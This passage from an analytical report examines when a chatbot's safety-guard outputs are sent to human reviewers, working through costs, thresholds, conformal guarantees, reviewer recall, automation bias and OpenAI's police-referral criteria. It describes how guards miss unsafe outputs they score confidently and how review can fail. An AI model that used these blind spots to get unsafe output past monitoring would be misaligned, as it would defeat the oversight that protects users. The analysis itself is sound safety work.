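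The $38 total can't be right. The test contained 150 errors, so each cost about 85 cents. The researchers set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Their formula seems to count every caught error twice, first by leaving it out of the missed errors and then by subtracting its cost. The published F1 scores imply that the learned rule caught about 105 of the 150 errors, so the true total is nearer $118, a saving of 7% rather than 70%.

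The mistake also makes plain uncertainty routing look better than it was. With the most common uncertainty measure, people reviewed 339 items, which would cost about $184 even if they caught every error. Both results make sense under Chow's rule, since a review here costs more than half as much as an error. In the worked example, a review costs 0.2% as much as a miss, so many more reviews are worthwhile.

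### Can an operator guarantee a maximum miss rate?

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the guard's scores are badly calibrated. For example, an operator could take 100 unsafe outputs that the guard wasn't trained on and sort them by score. To miss at most 10% of unsafe outputs, the operator would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and send every output at or above it to a reviewer. A new unsafe output from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in this ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the bottom ten, so the chance of a miss is 10/101, or 9.9%.

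To guarantee that at most 1% of unsafe outputs miss review, the operator needs at least 99 unsafe examples. With fewer, no threshold based on their scores can provide that guarantee, and the operator would have to review every output.

The guarantee has to apply to the unsafe class separately, because a 5% limit on errors across all outputs would let a guard miss every unsafe one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes class-conditional guarantees, which set a limit for each class. *Taming Variability* (2025) explains a related method, conformal risk control, which limits the average loss instead of the miss rate. An operator could use it to count missed weapon instructions more heavily than missed insults.

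Neither method limits the number of reviews. With the hypothetical guard, reviewers see 85 unsafe outputs in 945 reviews. To see 90, they would have to find five of the 15 unsafe outputs that the guard labelled safe. If the guard's scores didn't help rank the outputs it labelled safe, that would take about 3,000 more reviews.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tested a conformal rule for flagging scientific citations that don't support the claims attached to them, using 1,375 supported and 1,375 unsupported examples. The rule caught close to the promised share of bad citations when new examples resembled those used to calibrate it. The guarantee could fail when the difficulty of the bad citations changed. Recalibrating on examples from actual use restored the guarantee but gave people more to review.

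For a chatbot, the same problem could arise whenever users find a new way to phrase a request. The known unsafe outputs may also be unrepresentative from the start, because people tend to find the ones that a guard has already flagged. If the guard labels one kind of unsafe output safe and no one has ever found an example, the guarantee doesn't cover that kind. The guarantee is also an average over all unsafe outputs, so a guard could stay within a 10% limit on misses and still miss every case of self-harm.

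### What if the guard is confidently wrong?

Routing by confidence fails if the guard gives confident scores to the items it misclassifies. Tasawong and colleagues examined three guards' scores on SEA-SafeguardBench, and the guards often rated sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful. A rule that sends reviewers only the items with middling scores would therefore miss many of those that most need a person's judgement.

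A confident score on a sensitive item isn't always a mistake, but it can hide disagreement among annotators. Annotators may each be sure how to label criticism of a royal family and still disagree with one another, and a guard could learn one side's view. Its score then can't help route the item to a human reviewer.

Extreme scores can still be useful if they rank riskier items above safer ones. At C = 100, the important difference is between scores such as 0.001 and 0.01, which both look clearly safe on a chart. Tasawong and colleagues show where the scores lie, but not whether small differences near the ends of the scale separate safe items from sensitive ones.

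OLMo's results are more worrying, because it was wrong about a quarter of the items in its more confident half. Its calibration error was 31% on harmful items and only 6% on benign ones, so it probably missed many harmful items with high confidence. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Asking a model to reason first may not help either. When Bachar and colleagues tried it, the models became more confident but not better calibrated.

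One remedy is to run a second guard and send a reviewer the outputs on which the two guards disagree. Suppose the second guard flags 1% of the harmless or sensitive outputs that the first labelled safe, which adds about 90 reviews. If it also flags half of the 15 unsafe outputs that the first labelled safe, those reviews are clearly worthwhile. Even if it makes nearly all the same mistakes and catches only one of the 15, the reviews cost about 18 and prevent a loss of 100.

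*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares decisions on paired versions of a message, including versions that mix languages, and sends the message to human review if the decisions conflict. The researchers offer this as a simple baseline and warn that some groups may have their messages escalated more often than others. People who mix languages might wait longer for replies, even if every final decision were correct.

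Running the same model several times is less promising. Hu collected five answers per item and used their agreement to measure confidence. For all six general-purpose models, agreement ranked errors less well than the probability behind a single answer. Repeated runs can show that a model's answers vary, but they can't reveal an error it makes consistently. For example, if a model gives an unsafe output only a 1% chance of being unsafe, five independent runs will all label it safe 95% of the time.

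Of these methods, only random auditing doesn't depend on any model's judgement. The 181 daily checks in the worked example would find few of the confident misses, but over time they would show roughly how many there are and what kinds of content are involved. The operator could then train the guard on those kinds of content or use a separate rule to send them to review.

### The "human-first" proposal

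Some arguments for human review concern who should make a decision rather than how much harm an error would do. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes an approach that automates easy cases and leaves people to decide hard ones, which involve conflicting values, cultural context or unclear intent. In hard cases, the model supplies reasons and points to the relevant rules. The approach aims for decisions that people can accept as legitimate, even if accuracy alone would not justify the expense. This is a better argument for reviewing sensitive outputs than for reviewing unsafe ones, since few people dispute that bomb instructions should be blocked.

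*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "human-first approach" in which the AI flags content that is potentially unsafe or ambiguous, especially if its confidence is low, and people then review it. The researchers want reviewers from varied ethnic, regional, linguistic and educational backgrounds, with moderators from marginalised communities explaining local slurs and sensitivities. Borderline cases would go back into the training data.

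SafePhi is a classifier trained on ten merged datasets of human-labelled text, mostly about hate speech and offensive language. On held-out text from the same collection, it had an average F1 of 0.89 across the safe and unsafe classes, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.74 for Llama Guard. On five other tests, it scored between 0.42 and 0.56. The study involved no human reviewers and did not compare thresholds for sending items to review, although the researchers call the choice of threshold critical and recommend studying it.

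The experiments support one premise of the proposal, that automated moderators miss implicit hate. Llama Guard, for instance, labelled a demand to "send them back" as safe. But these misses are also a problem for the proposal, because reviewers never see hateful content that the AI confidently labels safe. Varied reviewers could improve decisions on flagged items, but finding the missed content would still require random audits or user reports.

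### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to check every output. It also doesn't list content moderation as a high-risk use, so Article 14 won't cover most chatbot guards, but it could matter for a chatbot that helps to select job applicants.

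The duty doesn't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, with exemptions for small companies, to give users at least six months to complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. People who reported a post can also complain about the platform's decision. The first decision can be automatic, but qualified staff must supervise the response to each complaint, and the platform may not decide the complaint "solely on the basis of automated means".

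These rules cover services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks. A chatbot that replies to one person in private probably falls outside them, but its operator could adopt the same procedure. Complaints would mostly alert reviewers to wrongly blocked outputs. They would be a poor way to find unsafe outputs that were missed, because someone who asked for bomb instructions and got them has no reason to complain.

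## How well do human reviewers perform, and how should review be tested?

The case for human review assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. In practice, they miss some of the unsafe outputs they read. Reviewer recall is the share of the unsafe items shown to reviewers that they recognise as unsafe. System recall is the share of all unsafe items that the model and the reviewers stop together. If a reviewer makes every decision to block, then:

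system recall = share of unsafe items routed to reviewers × reviewer recall

The hypothetical guard labels 85 of the 100 unsafe outputs as either unsafe or sensitive. If reviewers read all 85 and recognise 90% of them, system recall is 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%. Blocking everything with either label would stop 85%, so the reviewers lower system recall. Their benefit is that they release 860 outputs that aren't unsafe but would otherwise be blocked.

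### The three-action rule with fallible reviewers

Suppose again that the loss is 1 for a wrong block, 100 for a miss and 0.2 for a review. For an output with probability p of being unsafe, the expected loss is still 100p for allowing it and 1 − p for blocking it. But if reviewers miss 10% of unsafe outputs and never wrongly block other outputs, the expected loss for review rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.1 × 100p, or 0.2 + 10p.

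Review is cheaper than allowing if p is above about 0.0022, and cheaper than blocking if p is below about 0.073. With perfect reviewers, the range was 0.002 to 0.8. The lower limit hardly moves, because a reviewer who catches nine in ten unsafe outputs is still far better than nobody. The upper limit falls to an eleventh of its old value, because reviewers release some outputs that a block would have stopped. If reviewer recall is R, the rule becomes:

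review if r / (C × R) < p < (1 − r) / (1 + C × (1 − R))

If reviewers also wrongly blocked 5% of the other outputs, the range would narrow only slightly, to between 0.28% and 6.8%.

About 44% of the outputs that the guard labels unsafe really are unsafe, so the operator should now block them without review. Those labelled sensitive, at 3.7%, still deserve a reader. The table shows the results of several policies with 90% reviewer recall:

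| Policy | System recall | Other outputs blocked | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Block "unsafe", release the rest | 55% | 70 | 4,570 |
| Review "unsafe", release the rest | 49.5% | 0 | 5,075 |
| Block "unsafe", review "sensitive" | 82% | 70 | 2,034 |
| Review both labels | 76.5% | 0 | 2,539 |
| Block both labels | 85% | 860 | 2,360 |
| Review everything | 90% | 0 | 3,000 |

Reviewing both labels was the cheapest of these policies when reviewers were perfect. Now it costs more than blocking both.

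Even for the 820 outputs labelled sensitive, review is worthwhile only if reviewer recall is above about 79%. Below that, blocking them all costs less, at 790. Overall recall can be above this threshold when recall on the outputs labelled sensitive is below it. For example, if reviewers recognise 98% of the unsafe outputs labelled unsafe but only 75% of those labelled sensitive, their overall recall is 90%, yet the operator would do better to block all the outputs labelled sensitive.

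A second reviewer can widen the range again. If two people must both approve a release and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1% of unsafe outputs. Even at twice the cost, review is then better than blocking for outputs with up to a 30% probability of being unsafe. The real gain is probably smaller, because reviewers, like annotators, often make the same mistakes.

### What happens while an output waits?

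The operator also has to decide whether to hold an output until a reviewer has read it or release it immediately. Suppose half of the 0.2 comes from making the user wait. Releasing the output immediately saves 0.1 but adds an expected loss of 100p if the harm is done once the user reads it. Holding is therefore better if p is above 0.1%, which covers every output worth reviewing. Above 7.3%, the operator should block the output without review, although the user could still appeal and supply missing context.

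Reviewers may not read every output sent to them. Suppose the operator blocks everything labelled unsafe, but reviewers read only 80% of the sensitive queue. Automatically releasing the rest would let through six more unsafe outputs, lowering system recall from 82% to about 77%. Blocking the unread outputs instead would keep recall near 83%, but would also block about 158 outputs that aren't unsafe.

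While a person checks a held reply, the chatbot can still send the user something shorter at once, such as the details of a crisis line if the user mentions suicide.

### The low-prevalence effect

People tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people did an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

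Experience doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets in both jobs are often present in well under 1% of cases.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms, so detection may have risen partly because people lowered their threshold for reporting a target, much as an operator can lower a guard's threshold.

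Reviewers may also miss rare unsafe items because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials. If their explanation also holds for moderators, shorter shifts might reduce misses more than instructions to be careful.

These experiments tested how people search pictures, whereas someone reviewing chatbot outputs usually reads text. A reviewer may read every word of an unsafe reply and still misunderstand it, or may not know what the policy counts as unsafe. On the other hand, the text stays on screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that medical scans also stay visible, unlike the brief signals in older attention experiments. Rarity probably makes chatbot reviewers miss more unsafe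 replies too, but we can't assume that the 30% figure applies to them.

Routing also changes the share of unsafe outputs in what reviewers read. In the worked example, unsafe outputs make up 9% of the combined unsafe and sensitive queue, 3.7% of the sensitive queue and 1% of all outputs. Reviewing everything could therefore be worse than reviewing a selection. If reviewers missed 30% of unsafe outputs at a prevalence of 1%, reading all 10,000 outputs would give a system recall of 70% and a total cost of 5,000, compared with 4,570 without reviewers.

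Rarity is most worrying in audits of outputs that the guard labelled safe, of which only 0.17% are unsafe. If auditors miss 30% of those unsafe outputs, the operator will underestimate the guard's misses by 30%.

### Automation bias and Green's critique

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's verdict too much. In an experiment with simulated flight tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some people a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid. Those people did worse on the monitoring task than people who had no aid. A person who expects the computer to report every problem may stop looking for problems it misses.

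Someone reviewing chatbot outputs who sees the label "sensitive" may assume that the guard would have caught anything dangerous. If reviewers mostly copy the guard's label, they add cost and delay but correct few of its mistakes. In an audit of outputs labeled "safe", the label and the rarity of unsafe outputs both bias the reviewer toward finding nothing wrong.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are often unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to correct it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

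He writes about government decisions, such as those about bail or benefits, where the case for keeping a person involved is partly about rights and accountability. But his demand for evidence applies equally to a chatbot. Human review can still be useful. The invented reviewers more than halve the total cost if their recall on the sensitive queue is 90%, but the operator would do better without them if it is 75%. An operator has to test its own reviewers to learn which figure is closer to their actual recall.

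### How well do clinicians agree about chatbot replies?

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among experts on a task close to output review. They were validating VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. They rated five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Each aspect was rated as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm, or as "not relevant" where there was no risk to respond to.

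Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), which is good for such difficult judgements. The 25% disagreement rate that Bentley and colleagues report counts every item on which the three clinicians weren't unanimous. Pairs of clinicians rating the same item disagreed 17% of the time.

The most common disagreement was between best practice and high potential for harm, which accounted for 63 of the 229 disagreeing pairs. This is partly because a single serious fault, such as not giving a crisis line, is enough for the worst rating under the rubric. A clinician who overlooks that fault could give the same reply the best rating. Looking for expert disagreement only among replies with the middle rating would therefore miss many of the most serious disagreements.

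If we treat the majority rating as correct, the published counts also put individual clinicians' recall for the high-harm rating between about 87% and 96%. That range includes the 90% assumed in the worked example, but conditions were unusually favourable. The clinicians had trained together, used a detailed form, and gave the high-harm rating about a quarter of the time. All six worked for the same company, Spring Health. Each clinician's own vote also counted towards the majority, which makes their recall look higher.

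### The threshold for action

Reviewers who recognise a danger must still decide what to do about it. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes OpenAI's separate thresholds for banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI says its systems send the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. At the time, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

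A case in Canada shows why the second threshold matters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the suspect's account and that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning".

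Here, the automated system had routed the account to reviewers, who had recognised a violation. Higher recall at either stage would not have led to a referral without a lower threshold for action. The ban was also incomplete, because the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the attacker's name became public.

OpenAI's staff reportedly disagreed about the threshold for referrals. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting where investigators pushed for far more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The company's lawyers argued for more privacy. OpenAI also pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

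OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account today. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. If the earlier reported figure is right, that is more than 25 times the old annual rate, though growth in use could explain some of the rise.

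The number of referrals doesn't show how many were justified. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist quoted in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), expects more innocent users to be flagged. He compares this to automated reporting of child abuse images, which has flagged parents for photographing their child in the bath. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favours more openness from AI companies over more reports to the police.

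The Tumbler Ridge case alone can't show where the threshold should be, because it leaves out similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. Suppose that an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless police visit, and that the police can prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about. If p is the chance of an attack, a referral is worthwhile when p × 0.1 × 1,000 is more than 1 − p, which means when p is above about 1%. At that threshold, about 99 of every 100 referrals would concern people who were not going to attack anyone. If the police could prevent half of the attacks, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. Terms such as "credible" and "imminent" don't correspond to a particular probability, so outsiders can't tell what trade-off OpenAI has made.

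### What review costs users and reviewers

The most obvious drawback of human review in a live chat is delay. At one minute each, the 820 outputs labelled sensitive would take nearly 14 hours to read. Two full-time reviewers could read them in a day, but a user who asks a question at three in the morning would still have to wait unless a reviewer was on shift.

How long a human review can acceptably take depends on its purpose. OpenAI's employees review flagged conversations by teenagers before the company alerts a parent, and it aims to do this within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. An hour may be reasonable for checking an alert, though not if a teenager is in immediate danger. Holding an ordinary chatbot reply for an hour would effectively block it.

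Review also means that strangers read private conversations. If reviewers read all 945 outputs labelled unsafe or sensitive, 860 of those outputs will not be unsafe. Limiting what reviewers can see protects users' privacy, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged message may miss danger that appears only in the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that its reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information, but also look at the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time.

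The work can harm reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the material they reviewed had damaged their mental health. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians access to mental-health support, even though the conversations they rated were simulated.

A better classifier can reduce some of the burden on reviewers. OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). This saves time and spares many innocent images from inspection. However, reviewers still see as many abusive images, with fewer harmless ones in between. Blurring images, limiting shifts and letting people change tasks address that problem more directly.

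### How to test a review process

The most direct way to measure reviewer recall is to mix outputs that experts have already labelled into the ordinary queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and count how many of the unsafe ones reviewers recognise. Some of the test outputs should be safe or sensitive, to measure how often reviewers block outputs by mistake. The unsafe ones should include difficult cases that the guard labelled sensitive, because a test made up mostly of obvious cases, such as bomb recipes, would overstate recall.

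Measuring a recall near 90% to within 5 points takes about 138 unsafe items. If the operator added them all to one day's sensitive queue, unsafe outputs would rise from 3.7% to 17.5% of the queue, and reviewers might do better because the targets were less rare. Adding five a day would take four weeks but raise the share only to 4.2%. Reviewers should know that the queue contains hidden test items but not which ones they are, and staff must remove each test item before anyone acts on it, for example by calling the police about an invented threat.

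Hidden items are less reliable for improving performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (cases with known answers) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An operator who finds low recall may therefore need a second reviewer instead of more hidden items.

Blind second review tests reviewers on real outputs. A second person labels a random share of the queue without seeing the first person's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. Suppose each reviewer correctly identifies 27 unsafe outputs, and 24 of these are the same. The second reviewer recognised 24 of the first one's 27, or 89%, and the estimated number of unsafe outputs in the sample is 27 × 27 / 24, or about 30. This assumes that their misses are independent. If neither recognises a new slang term, the estimate will be too low and both reviewers will look better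 than they are. The operator should rotate the pairs so that two people with the same habits don't always check each other.

The operator can test for automation bias in the same queue by hiding the guard's label from reviewers on a random half of the items. If reviewers recognise more of the unsafe outputs when they can't see the label "sensitive", the operator should stop showing it, or show it only after they have decided.

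The operator also needs to audit a random sample of outputs labelled safe, because hidden items and second reviews don't reveal unsafe outputs that the guard failed to send to reviewers. Mixing the audited outputs unmarked into the ordinary queue would stop reviewers from assuming they are safe. With the 181 daily checks described earlier, about 3% of the combined queue would be unsafe, compared with 0.17% of the audited outputs alone. To estimate how many unsafe outputs the guard missed in the sample, the operator can divide the number reviewers find there by their recall on similar hidden items.

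An operator should record what happens at each stage so that it can tell which one caused a failure. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers received no parental alerts after explicit discussion of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. The conversations lasted up to an hour. OpenAI later said that accounts must be linked for three hours before alerts can arrive, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). The institute replied that only some of its accounts were inside that window, and it received four alerts in wider testing. An outsider can't tell whether the classifier missed the other conversations, a reviewer dismissed them, or the alerts were delayed. OpenAI could check its records of when each conversation was flagged, read and acted on.

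The last comparison is between human review and two alternatives: blocking the whole batch or relying on a model. The operator can make it without releasing suspect outputs, by having reviewers label a held batch and calculating what would have happened under each alternative. It should set the costs and the minimum reviewer recall before it sees the results. In the worked example, the minimum is 79% for the sensitive queue, and a measured recall of 90% from 138 hidden items would be clearly above it.

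A second model could be a serious alternative to human reviewers. Bentley and colleagues tested four language models as judges, which found between 77% and 85% of the cases that most clinicians considered highly harmful. For the invented sensitive queue, human reviewers with 90% recall would cost 164 in reviews and 300 in missed unsafe outputs, or 464 in total. A model with 85% recall and a negligible running cost would cost 450, provided that it blocked nothing by mistake. The difference is too small to choose between them without a test on the operator's own outputs, and the people and the model may catch different unsafe outputs.

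Decisions to ban a user or call the police need a separate test, because reviewers can agree that a conversation is dangerous but disagree about what to do. Two teams could independently apply the written criteria to the same set of past cases, including many that led to no harm. Neither team should know how the cases ended, since the warning signs will seem obvious to anyone who knows that the user later killed someone.
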